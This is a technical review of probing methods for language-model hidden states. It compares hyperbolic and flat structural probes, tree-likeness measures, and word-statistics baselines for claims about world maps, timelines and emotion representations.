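As printed, the function turns each word into a single number. All the words would then lie on a line and the spanning tree would always be a chain, so the code presumably works on each coordinate separately. Either way, the function compares each word with the origin instead of with the other word, so this is a new probe rather than a replication.

On BERT's last layer, Pal and Pawar's RBF probe reached a UUAS of 69.71%, and the linear probe reached 66.65%. On BERT-large's last layer, the RBF probe led by only 0.67 points. They also passed words through GPT-2 one at a time, so that no hidden state could reflect the rest of the sentence. In that test, the RBF probe's results varied erratically from layer to layer, which they couldn't explain, while the linear probe's were fairly steady.

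Pal and Pawar conclude that the RBF probe is more effective than the linear one for BERT, but that UUAS isn't enough to judge a probe. They would like UUAS to reflect how strongly a probe predicts each edge and to penalise false edges. Penalising false edges seems unnecessary for spanning trees, because a spanning tree has as many edges as the true tree, so every false edge already means that a true one is missing.

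These scores are hard to compare across papers. None of the four studies tests the Poincaré probe and the RBF probe on the same hidden states, and their flat probes alone differ by more than 20 points in English:

| Study | Hidden states | English text | UUAS, flat (%) | UUAS, alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | BERT-base, layer 7 | Penn Treebank | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| Auyespek and colleagues | BERT, best setting for each probe | Universal Dependencies | 79.17 | 78.82 |
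| White and colleagues | Multilingual BERT, last layer | Universal Dependencies | 57.96 | 62.77 |
| Pal and Pawar | BERT, last layer | Universal Dependencies | 66.65 | 69.71 |

### Trees of reasoning steps

Recent work applies hyperbolic probes to larger models and to reasoning instead of grammar. In *HyperGuide*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct continue maths problems in many ways. These continuations form a tree, where each node is a partial solution and each edge is a reasoning step. They trained a small neural network to map the model's hidden states into a 64-dimensional Poincaré ball, so that later steps lie further from the starting problem and nodes close together in the tree lie close together in the ball.

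On new problems, the hyperbolic probe's distance from the start ordered 94.5% of pairs of nodes correctly by depth, compared with 87.3% for a flat probe trained the same way. When given a node and two others, the hyperbolic probe identified which of the two was nearer to the first in 88.7% of cases, and the flat probe in 78.2%. When the nodes were on different branches, the figures were 82.1% and 69.8%. Guessing would give 50% on all three tests.

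The gaps between the curved and flat probes are larger than those for syntax, but Liu and colleagues' flat probe uses plain distances, which flat space is known to handle poorly. A flat probe with squared distances would have been a stronger comparison. A node's depth is also easy to find, because the model numbers its steps in the text. The test across branches is more informative, though depth helps there too, since two nodes far down different branches are usually far apart.

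Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, trained a similar probe on labels that don't describe a tree. The probe ranks hidden states by how uncertain the model is about the next token, measured by entropy. On new problems, distance from the centre of the ball ordered 82 to 89% of pairs correctly. They also used this probe and a flat one to edit hidden states during maths problems. Averaged over six combinations of model and test, accuracy rose by 0.64 points with the hyperbolic probe and fell by 0.21 with the flat one. This comparison measures how useful the probes are for editing, and doesn't show that the states form a tree.

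The largest difference between hyperbolic and flat probes comes from *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* (Raj, 2026), which compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a related model that DeepSeek trained for reasoning. Raj's five-dimensional probes predicted how many steps apart two points in a logical argument were. *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, also by Raj, reports that the hyperbolic probe reached a rank correlation of 0.967 at the last layer of both models. The flat probe reached 0.955 at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only 0.488 at that of the reasoning model, where it had scored about 0.97 up to layer 21.

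The arguments in this experiment were unbranched chains of one to five steps. A chain fits on a straight line, so flat and hyperbolic space can both represent it exactly, and the extra room of hyperbolic space isn't needed. Raj infers that the advantage must come from the model's own geometry. But the hidden states' lengths also varied much more at the last layer than two layers earlier, and a probe that squeezes every vector into a ball may just handle extreme lengths better. Testing a flat probe that rescaled or squeezed its inputs in a similar way would help separate these explanations.

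Researchers can also look for tree-like distances without training a probe. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored the distances between raw hidden states on a scale from 0, for a perfect tree, to 1. The middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B scored about 0.995, and the last layer scored between 0.55 and 0.68, depending on the type of text. Structural probes recovered syntax best from BERT's middle layers. If Qwen's middle layers contain similar trees, a probe must isolate the part of the hidden state that contains them, because the distances between whole hidden states are almost nothing like those in a tree.

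## Does a better fit show that the hidden states share the probe's geometry?

Hidden states are lists of numbers and have no curvature until someone chooses a way to measure the distances between them. A structural probe combines a chosen distance with a map that it learns from annotated trees, and its score depends on both, as well as on how researchers trained it. The Poincaré probe recovered more of BERT's syntax than a flat probe did, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the syntax may be arranged more like a Poincaré ball than like flat space. But a curved probe could score higher because of its map or its training, even if the curvature contributes nothing.

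### A depth probe that only looks curved

In the Poincaré depth probe, the curvature really does contribute nothing. This probe predicts how many edges separate a word from the root, using the squared distance between the word's point and the centre of the ball. By the formulas in Chen and colleagues' appendix, a point x lies at a distance of 2 artanh‖x‖ from the centre, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The probe's two matrices, P and Q, send the hidden state h to a point with ‖x‖ = tanh‖QPh‖. The distance is therefore

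d(0, x) = 2 artanh(tanh‖QPh‖) = 2‖QPh‖

The Poincaré probe predicts depth as 4‖QPh‖². A flat depth probe predicts ‖Bh‖², which is equal when B = 2QP. Conversely, any flat probe of the same rank can be written as a Poincaré probe by setting P = B/2 and Q to the identity matrix. The two probes can therefore compute the same functions, and training minimises the same loss for both.

On BERT-base, the Poincaré probe found the root in 91.3% of sentences and the flat probe in 88.0%. Curvature can't explain this difference, so it must come from the probes' ranks, their training or rounding errors. A flat probe with all 768 dimensions can compute everything that a 64-dimensional Poincaré depth probe can, so it didn't lack capacity. The flat probe may have overfitted more, or the Poincaré probe may have reached a better solution because it trains two matrices instead of one. The flat scores are also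 identical to those Hewitt and Manning published in 2019, which suggests that Chen and colleagues didn't retrain that probe under their own settings. On ELMo's starting word vectors, the Poincaré probe did worse, with a correlation of 0.49 between true and predicted depths compared with 0.56 for the flat probe, so scores can evidently change a fair amount when the geometry is irrelevant.

Curvature can affect depth predictions when a single probe has to fit both depths and distances. Chen and colleagues also trained such probes, and the Poincaré probe found the root in 88.6% of sentences, compared with 83.3% for the flat probe.

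The same cancellation can happen in whole networks. *What Survives Composition?* (Alvarado, 2026), a survey of hyperbolic neural networks, considers layers that each move their input from curved space to flat space, do an ordinary calculation there and move the result back. If every layer makes these moves at the same point, each layer's first move undoes the previous layer's last, and the stack computes the same features as a flat network. Curvature can then matter only at the ends of the network or through its effect on training.

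The cancellation also applies to one version of the probe that Zhang and colleagues trained to rank hidden states by the model's uncertainty. This version ranks states by their distance from the centre of the ball, which is twice the length of a flat vector. Curvature could affect that ranking only through another part of the training loss, which compares distances between pairs of states. The default version ranks states by their position relative to a learned point on the edge of the ball, and curvature does change what that version can compute.

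### Squared distances don't need curvature

Curvature does make a difference to the distance between two words. The usual argument for it is that hyperbolic distances are close to those in a tree, but that argument is about unsquared distances, so it doesn't apply to the Poincaré probe, which squares them.

Take a root with two children, which are 1 edge from the root and 2 edges from each other. Place the root at the centre and each child at a distance of 1, in directions at right angles. In flat space, the squared distance between the children is 1² + 1² = 2, exactly as required. At a curvature of −1,

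cosh d = cosh 1 × cosh 1 ≈ 2.381

so d ≈ 1.513 and d² ≈ 2.29, which is about 15% too large. The hyperbolic probe has to narrow the angle to about 82 degrees, while flat space needs no correction.

Narrower angles could still help a probe with few dimensions separate branches, which would explain why Chen and colleagues found the largest gains at low ranks. Their appendix gives results for two-dimensional probes trained on distances and depths together. The second column below gives the squared distance between two words that are each four edges from the root, on separate branches at right angles to each other. The true tree distance between these words is 8.

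| Curvature | Squared distance in the example | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 8.0 | 24.3 | 0.51 | 77.6 |
| −0.1 | 8.5 | 38.7 | 0.68 | 80.6 |
| −0.5 | 10.0 | 39.1 | 0.69 | 80.8 |
| −1 | 11.2 | 40.5 | 0.70 | 81.5 |

Going from flat space to a curvature of −0.1 changes the distance in the example by 6%, and UUAS rises by 14.4 points. Going from −0.1 to −1 changes the distance by another 31%, but UUAS rises by only 1.8 points. Perhaps a little curvature helps a lot in two dimensions, where a tree in flat space is very crowded. But the results could look much the same if the flat probe had been trained differently from the other three. Running the Poincaré probe at a curvature of −0.001, where it is practically flat, would help distinguish these explanations. If curvature is responsible for the gain, UUAS should fall back to about 24%.

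### Very different distances beat the same flat probe

White and colleagues' kernel probe also recovered more edges than a flat probe. Its kernel places every word on a sphere and keeps squared distances below 2, while hyperbolic distances have no upper limit. If the Poincaré probe's success showed that the hidden states have a hyperbolic geometry, the kernel probe's success would show, by the same reasoning, that they have a spherical one.

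The two studies used different BERT models and layers, so in principle both inferences could be right. Chen and colleagues' appendix has a comparison on a single layer, however. To make the contest fairer, they gave the flat probe two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, and measured ordinary flat distances between the results:

| UUAS (%) | Flat, no nonlinear function | Flat, ReLU | Flat, sigmoid | Flat, tanh | Poincaré |
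|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors | 18.7 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| ELMo's starting word vectors | 26.7 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| Word order only | 48.3 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.9 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 83.7 |

On BERT, all three nonlinear flat probes did slightly better than the Poincaré probe, although the distance correlation was 0.88 for all four. It was 0.84 for the ordinary flat probe, which has no nonlinear function. The improvement apparently came from adding some nonlinearity, and the kind of nonlinearity made little difference.

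The Poincaré probe still scores lower than the nonlinear flat probes on inputs that contain no syntax, such as ELMo's starting vectors. Its scores on BERT and on those vectors differ by 57.9 points, compared with at most 54.7 for the other probes. This makes it slightly the best of the five by Chen and colleagues' standard that a good probe should respond only to syntax that is present. That is a reason to use the probe, but it doesn't show that BERT's hidden states are curved.

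### Does the reasoning model's own geometry explain Raj's result?

Raj's workshop study, *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, reports a much larger gap. At the last layer of the reasoning model, the rank correlation was 0.967 for the hyperbolic probe and 0.488 for the flat one, and the flat probe's average error was about six times as large. In *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, Raj argues that because unbranched chains fit equally well into flat and hyperbolic space, the hyperbolic probe's advantage "has to come from the representation structure itself".

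The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the hyperbolic probe places the hidden states on a line through the centre of the ball, with state i at position tanh(aᵢ), where aᵢ is a weighted sum of the state's coordinates. Distances along such a line simply add up, so

d(i, j) = 2|aᵢ − aⱼ|

A flat probe with 2aᵢ as its only coordinate predicts exactly the same distances. If the hyperbolic probe succeeded by finding such a line, then a flat probe with a correlation of 0.967 also exists, and training failed to find it. Otherwise, the hyperbolic probe must have used its five dimensions to bend or squeeze the hidden states in a way that improved its predictions. That improvement could reflect the model's geometry, or it could result from scale.

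Some evidence points to scale as the cause. Between layer 25 and layer 27, the last one, the average length of the hidden states fell from 1,333 to 782, and the reported variance of their lengths rose from 39.7 to 124.4. A variance of 124.4 means the lengths typically differ from their average by only 1.4%, which seems too little to ruin a probe, but the difference would be 16% if 124.4 is actually a standard deviation.

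Mapping vectors into the Poincaré ball can even out their lengths because of rounding. In exact arithmetic, a point's distance from the centre stays proportional to the length of its vector. But the mapping uses tanh, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh of anything much above 9 to 1, so software usually moves such points to a fixed distance just inside the edge. Long vectors then all end up equally far from the centre, which amounts to normalising them. Raj's probe also used spectral normalisation, which limits how much a matrix can stretch its input, and a step that rescales distances. Raj doesn't say whether the flat probe had these as well.

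Raj's explanation is that the reasoning model compresses its hidden states at the last layer, so flat distances lose resolution. The effective number of dimensions fell from 45.5 to 25.8 there, while it was still 43.1 in the ordinary Qwen model, whose flat probe did well. But a chain needs only one dimension, so 25.8 should be more than enough.

The choice of tokens also affected the probe's score about as much as the choice of geometry did. At the last layer, the hyperbolic probe's correlation was 0.871 on words like "Wait" and "Therefore", 0.468 on the last token, and 0.390 on an average over all tokens.

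Raj calls the study preliminary. A further test could give both probes the same normalisation. Another could remove the exponential map from the trained hyperbolic probe and continue training it as a flat probe. If the flat probe then reached about 0.97, there would be no difference in fit to attribute to the geometry of the model's hidden states.

### Changing the distance and nothing else

Results for flat space can depend heavily on the choice of method. Alvarado cites Nickel and Kiela's experiment on predicting missing links between nouns in WordNet, where every method used five dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the hyperbolic method scored 0.825. A flat method based on distance scored 0.024, and another flat method, which allows for a fixed shift between a noun and its category, scored 0.545. The two flat methods differed more from each other than the better one did from the hyperbolic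 method. To isolate the effect of curvature, Alvarado recommends freezing the model and matching feature scale, loss and classifier capacity.

*HPS*, one person's project on detecting harmful requests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared probes that differed only in the distance they used. Curvature helped rank requests from the same category of harm close together, but it didn't help assign requests to the right category.

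In their editing experiment, Zhang and colleagues also compared the hyperbolic probe with a flat one, trained in the same way but with zero curvature. Edits from the hyperbolic probe fixed 93 maths problems and broke 64, while those from the flat probe fixed 73 and broke 85. This is the best evidence so far that curvature can be useful in a probe of a language model, but removing the curvature also changed how the directions of the edits were set. The hyperbolic probe moves each state towards a learned point on the edge of the ball, so the direction depends on where the state is. As the curvature goes to zero, that point recedes to infinity, and the direction becomes the same for every state in the probe's space. Testing a flat probe that moved states towards a nearby point, so that its directions also varied, would show whether curvature was necessary. Zhang and colleagues also chose the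 step length by testing the hyperbolic probe on separate problems. They then set the flat probe's steps to produce edits of about the same size, which may not have been the best size for the flat probe.

Testing a range of curvatures is more informative than comparing one curved probe with one flat probe, but only if the probe can't adjust its scale to compensate. The effect of curvature depends on √κ × r, where −κ is the curvature and r is the distance from the centre, so doubling all the distances and dividing the curvature by four leaves the shape the same. Alvarado shows that a method that divides squared distances by an adjustable temperature can offset such a change exactly. Chen and colleagues' probe can't do this, because its squared distances have to equal numbers of edges. At a curvature of −1, a word of depth 4 has to lie 2 from the centre, where a sideways step is 81% longer than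 it would be in flat space, so the probe is using clearly curved space.

A bad score at high curvature isn't necessarily good evidence about the structure of the data. In *Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering with Hyperbolic Representations* (2025), a question-answering model with a hyperbolic layer worked well at starting curvatures of 0.1 and 1. (The paper gives curvatures without the minus sign.) At 10, it answered only 2.21% of questions correctly on one dataset and 0.22% on another. The paper concludes that the curvature should match the structure of the data, but scores this close to zero on both datasets look more like failed training.

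To test for curvature, researchers also need a null model in which the tree is known to be flat. They could create artificial hidden states using Coenen and colleagues' arrangement, in which each edge is a step perpendicular to all the others, and add some noise. If the Poincaré probe also beat the flat probe on these states, its advantage on BERT would not be evidence of curvature. A network with random weights would be a less suitable null because it would test whether training produced the tree, not whether the tree is curved.

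### Hyperbolic models that are nearly flat

Even models designed to be hyperbolic may hardly use the curvature. Several vision-language models, starting with MERU in 2023, map images and captions into hyperbolic space. Training brings matching pairs together and pushes general descriptions towards the centre and specific images further out. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) audited seven released models from three such families.

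They measured a quantity close to √κ × r, where r is a point's distance from the origin and κ is the size of the curvature. The largest value for images was 0.37, at which curvature stretches distances perpendicular to the radius by about 2%. A 10% stretch would require a value of 0.84. In two of the models, the hyperbolic distance between an image and a caption was typically within 0.2% of the flat distance.

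Kim and colleagues also found a reason why training might flatten the space. The loss requires each image to lie inside its caption's cone, so that the cones record which concepts are more general. Lowering the curvature widens the cones, and a wide enough cone contains nearly everything. In the trained models, the captions' cones were at or near their maximum width, so the models met the requirement without learning which concepts are more general. The curvature still fell when the researchers removed that part of the loss, so this isn't the whole explanation.

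The audit doesn't show that the models lack a hierarchy. One test checked whether specific concepts lie further out than the general concepts they belong to more often than in shuffled pairs. It could reliably detect only differences of about 13.5 percentage points or more, and the largest difference in the released models was about 5 points.

A few months later, Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, reached the same conclusion by removing the curvature. They trained four kinds of hyperbolic model, each in two sizes, on 3 million captioned images. Within the first tenth of training, every model's curvature fell to the lowest value the software allowed. When they deleted the exponential map from the trained models, average image classification accuracy changed by at most 0.09 points and average retrieval scores by at most 0.23.

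That experiment left open whether curvature had helped during training, so Byrman and colleagues also trained a flat version of each model from scratch with the same data and losses. The flat versions had higher averages in six of eight classification comparisons and seven of eight retrieval comparisons. They also did better on 30 of 40 measures of how far wrong answers were from the right ones in WordNet's hierarchy. This shows that the hyperbolic models' results don't depend on curvature, but the differences are too small to show that flat space is better, given only one training run per model. The flat versions also placed general and specific items at the same distances from the centre as the hyperbolic models did, so the arrangement comes from the losses.

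These results may not carry over to probes, because they come from models that learn their own points, and a probe's labels can push its points into more strongly curved space, as Chen and colleagues' labels do. But anyone who reports a hyperbolic probe's score could easily repeat the checks by also reporting √κ × r and the score without the exponential map.

### Measuring tree-likeness directly

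One can also test whether distances are tree-like without training a probe, using the standard measure, Gromov's δ. Any four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. Each split gives a sum, the distance within one pair plus the distance within the other. δ is half the difference between the two largest sums, which is always 0 in a tree. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give sums of 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41.

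To compare datasets of different sizes, researchers usually divide by the diameter, the largest distance between any two points. *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2024) gives the common form:

δ_rel = 2δ / diameter

δ_rel lies between 0, for a perfect tree, and 1. The square's value is about 0.59, the highest possible for points in flat space of any dimension. To see why, let p and q be the two distances in the largest sum, and s the second-largest sum. Ptolemy's inequality, which holds for any four points in flat space, implies that pq ≤ s²/2. If p and q both equal the diameter D, then s is at least √2 D, so δ_rel is at most 2 − √2, or about 0.59. If p and q are unequal, this upper limit is smaller.

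Yang and colleagues' atlas of language models reports scores above this limit, about 0.995 for the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and up to 0.68 for its last layer, although they measured ordinary flat distances between hidden states. Their printed formula also leaves out the factor of 2, and without it the limit would be only 0.29. They must therefore have calculated something other than what they describe, so the scores can't be taken as evidence that distances in the middle layers are unlike those in a tree. The same doubt applies to their comparisons between models, such as the one on programming prompts, where a version of Qwen trained on code scored 0.44 and the base model 0.68.

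Points with no tree structure can also have low scores. *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* (2024) considers random points from a normal distribution in flat space. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances between them become nearly equal, like the distances between the leaves of a star-shaped tree, and δ goes to 0. In 4,096 dimensions, four random points typically have a δ_rel of about 0.01. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* cites δ values of 0.08 to 0.12 for the token vectors of several language models as evidence that they are hyperbolic. To tell whether these values are low, we need the same calculation on random points with the same number of dimensions and the same spread. Only a score clearly below that of the random points would suggest a tree.

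Noise is also a problem, because a dataset's δ is normally defined as the largest value over all sets of four points, and one unusual set can determine it. *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (2012) found δ to be quite sensitive to noise in graphs. Dividing by the diameter adds another weakness, because a single token far from all the others increases the diameter and pushes δ_rel towards 0.

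The result also depends on whether the researcher squares the distances. Suppose a model stored a chain of four words exactly as the structural probe assumes, with squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the first word to the others. The squared distances have a δ of 0, as in any tree. But the plain distances are 1, 1.41 and 1.73, and their δ_rel is 0.06. Someone who measured only plain distances would conclude that the tree was imperfect.

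*Fitting trees to ℓ₁-hyperbolic distances* (2024) fits a tree to the data and measures how much the tree distorts the distances. By this test, datasets commonly used in graph neural network research were far from tree-like. For language models, researchers can also compare the fitted tree with the sentence's grammar, whereas a low δ could come from a tree that has nothing to do with grammar.

Even this method could miss a tree that occupies only 64 of several thousand dimensions, unless researchers first pick out those dimensions. They usually do so by training a probe on annotated trees, which makes the measurement depend on the annotations.

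## Can word statistics or the test data explain what a probe finds?

A probe can succeed with little contribution from a language model's layers if the words in its examples are already associated with the label. For instance, names of French towns tend to appear in texts that mention Paris, so a probe could place the towns in western Europe from word associations alone. The test data can also contain an accidental clue to the label, as when all the examples of a class come from one dataset. Researchers have recently examined both possibilities. The first is relevant to the maps and timelines that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2.

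### Maps and timelines without a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world. Their two largest datasets contain 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. Linear probes on three Llama-2 models reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for latitude and longitude, and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Nonlinear probes raised R² by at most 0.02. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that the models learn representations that reflect the real world.

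Static embeddings capture little besides word statistics, because they depend only on which words occur near each other. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with three standard sets of static embeddings, using the same probes and the same split into training and test data. It represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, without passing the name through a network. The R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Word associations alone therefore give more than half of Llama-2's score.

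To see which associations matter, Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors are most similar to those of place names in each direction. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", western ones to American universities such as Purdue, and southern ones to words such as "dengue". A probe can add up many such weak clues, even though none of these words is a coordinate.

The language models still do much better, and the extra coordinates in their hidden states explain little of the gap. When Barenholtz compressed the hidden states of Llama-2-7B to 300 numbers, the same size as the static embeddings, the R² for places fell only from 0.88 to about 0.86. Averaging the vectors that Llama-2 looks up for each token, before any layer has processed them, gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so the rest of the gain must come from the layers.

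Part of what the layers do is work out which place or person a name refers to. Averaged word vectors can't do this, so Barenholtz also tried embeddings with a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares them on the places and people that have such a vector:

| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
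|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia on places and Llama-2 on year of death. For places, they match Pythia only in R², and Pythia's median error is less than half theirs. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can offset many accurate predictions. Pythia apparently predicts most places more accurately than the article vectors do but makes some very large errors.

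The article vectors also have two advantages over a language model. Barenholtz gives them the identity of each place or person, which the model has to infer from the name, and they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed associations can be enough, not as a fair comparison with a language model.

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) recovered information about time and place without training a probe. The researchers took text vectors from commercial embedding models, averaged the vectors of a few early texts and those of a few late texts separately, and used the difference between the two averages as a time direction. Projecting other texts onto this direction put them in roughly chronological order. With so few examples, the method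 can hardly have learned the order from its labels. But word statistics could still explain the result, because speeches from different decades mention different people and events.

### Is knowing the country enough?

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that the model might store only each place's country. Barenholtz measured how well a probe could do in that case. Predicting each place's position as the average for all places in its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any language model in the study. For year of death, predicting from the century alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00.

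Barenholtz then tested how well each probe orders places within a country, by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates and correlating what was left. The correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 for Llama-2, and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. For people within the same century, no correlation was above 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the language models do better mostly because they sort places into the right country and people into the right century, which richer word associations could also do.

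These figures show that a probe can reach a high R² even if the model has no map, but they aren't evidence against a map, because an accurate map would also put places in the right countries. The result for centuries is even less informative, because the probe on Llama-2 is typically off by about a century and so couldn't order people within a century even if the model had a timeline.

Llama-2's hidden states also contain more detail about position within a country than the first correlations suggest. Barenholtz removed everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country and trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Nearly all the variance lies between countries, so the original probe's fit depended mainly on getting the countries right, and it apparently missed finer detail as a result. Removing what the static embeddings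 could still predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this detail is not linearly predictable from averaged word vectors.

A harder test is to leave out whole regions. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time and measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to a target's true location than the target's own predicted location was. Guessing would give 0.5. For Llama-2-70b, leaving out countries raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put missing countries in the right direction relative to others but at the wrong absolute position. Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, and every representation did worse than guessing the average position. When blocks of death years were left out, the language models did slightly better than guessing the average, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while all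 the static embeddings did worse than that guess.

Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even for new places and people, can't by itself distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, but doesn't claim that language models lack a model of the world. The largest model in the study has 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better on missing continents. The static baseline probably also understates what word associations can do, because averaging ignores word order.

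### Pain and emotion

The same baseline applies to claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in 25 language models that separates sentences about pain from matched sentences about fear, other negative emotions and neutral events. It separated held-out sentences with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. Barenholtz obtained 0.85 to 0.88 with static embeddings, while the best keyword-counting baseline had reached 0.73. Static embeddings were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which the language models could do.

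Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories written by a language model that was told not to name the emotion or use synonyms for it. This was meant to ensure that the directions captured the concept and not the word. But a story about a desperate man still contains words such as "arrest" or "debt". The original stories weren't available, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another language model had written about 12 emotions under the same instructions. Static embeddings identified the right emotion in 41 to 51% of the held-out stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. Even directions built only from the vectors for the emotion words reached 28 to 33%.

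Banning the emotion's name is therefore a weak control, since the related vocabulary is enough to do well. The comparison doesn't show how much a language model would add on these stories, because Barenholtz tested only static embeddings on them. Both original studies report that adding their directions to hidden states changes what the models do, and a static baseline can't test for that effect.

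### How word counts produce circles and maps

It may seem surprising that a table of which words occur together should contain a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why it does. They start from a score for each pair of words that is close to

log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are the words' overall frequencies. The score is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Earlier work had shown that word2vec, a standard method for training static embeddings, finds vectors whose inner products approximate these scores.

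The main assumption is that for words such as months, the score depends only on how far apart they are. March and April then have the same score as September and October. Here is a small example with four seasons. Suppose a season's score is 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons next to it, and 0 with the opposite one. These vectors have exactly those inner products:

| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (1, 1, 0) |
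| Spring | (1, 0, 1) |
| Summer | (1, −1, 0) |
| Autumn | (1, 0, −1) |

For example, winter and spring give 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 1. The first coordinate is the same for every season, and the other two put the seasons on a circle in the right order. The circle follows from the pattern of the scores, without any input specifying that the year is a cycle.

With more words, the same reasoning gives a series of waves. If the score depends only on separation around a cycle, the directions along which the vectors vary are sine and cosine waves: one pair that completes one cycle a year, another that completes two, and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that scores for months and years fall off roughly exponentially with separation. The wave with frequency k then has an amplitude of

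a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ measures how quickly the scores fall off. Slow waves are therefore the largest. If σ is half a year, the yearly wave accounts for nearly four times as much variance as the half-yearly one. This is why a plot of the two main directions shows a circle, and why the smaller directions look like ripples on it.

Historical years don't repeat, so their waves form an open curve. Places vary in two dimensions and form a curved sheet. For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory predicts that the main directions vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns in word embeddings and in a language model's hidden states.

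The theory also explains why linear probes recover dates and coordinates. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line, and a probe learns the weights from its labels. By the theory's estimate, the best probe's squared error falls as 1/r for a timeline and more slowly, as 1/√r, for a map, where r is the number of directions the probe can use.

This suggests a reason for the poor results on missing continents. Suppose a model stores the position x as sin x, and a linear probe is trained on points between −1 and 1, where the curve is almost straight. The probe will put a point whose true position is 2 at about 1. A linear probe can therefore fail badly outside its training range even if the model's map is orderly. Barenholtz's result therefore doesn't show that there is no map.

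Karkada and colleagues also deleted the scores between months from a table covering 25,000 words. They left out "May" because it has other meanings. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". Because the pattern involves so many words, deleting the few scores between months barely changes it.

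The theory is convincing for word embeddings, where the vectors come from these scores. The evidence for language models is that their representations have similar shapes, but those shapes would arise from any similarities that depend only on separation, whatever their source. A model that had learned about the seasons in some other way, but treated all the months alike, would also arrange them in a circle. The theory also doesn't cover context. Karkada and colleagues show that when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer, which a fixed vector for each word can't explain.

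### The same argument for hierarchies

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend this reasoning to trees of concepts, such as the one in WordNet. They found that words closer together in this tree occur together more often. Suppose that "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" each have a score of 4 with themselves, 2 with the other word in the same branch, and 1 with the words in the other branch. The size of each pattern of variation is then:

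| Pattern (flower, tree, bird, fish) | What it separates | Size |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Plants from animals | 4 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 4 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Flowers from trees | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Birds from fish | 4 − 2 = 2 |

The split between plants and animals is larger than the splits inside each branch because words in the same branch have higher scores than words in different branches. Nava and Wyart prove that this ordering from coarse to fine holds for symmetric trees of any depth, as long as the scores fall with distance. They confirmed it in word2vec for many parts of WordNet. In Gemma 2B, they found much closer agreement with the prediction than when they shuffled the words. The Gemma test used the readout vectors, which are the same in every sentence, so it doesn't show how hidden states arrange concepts in context.

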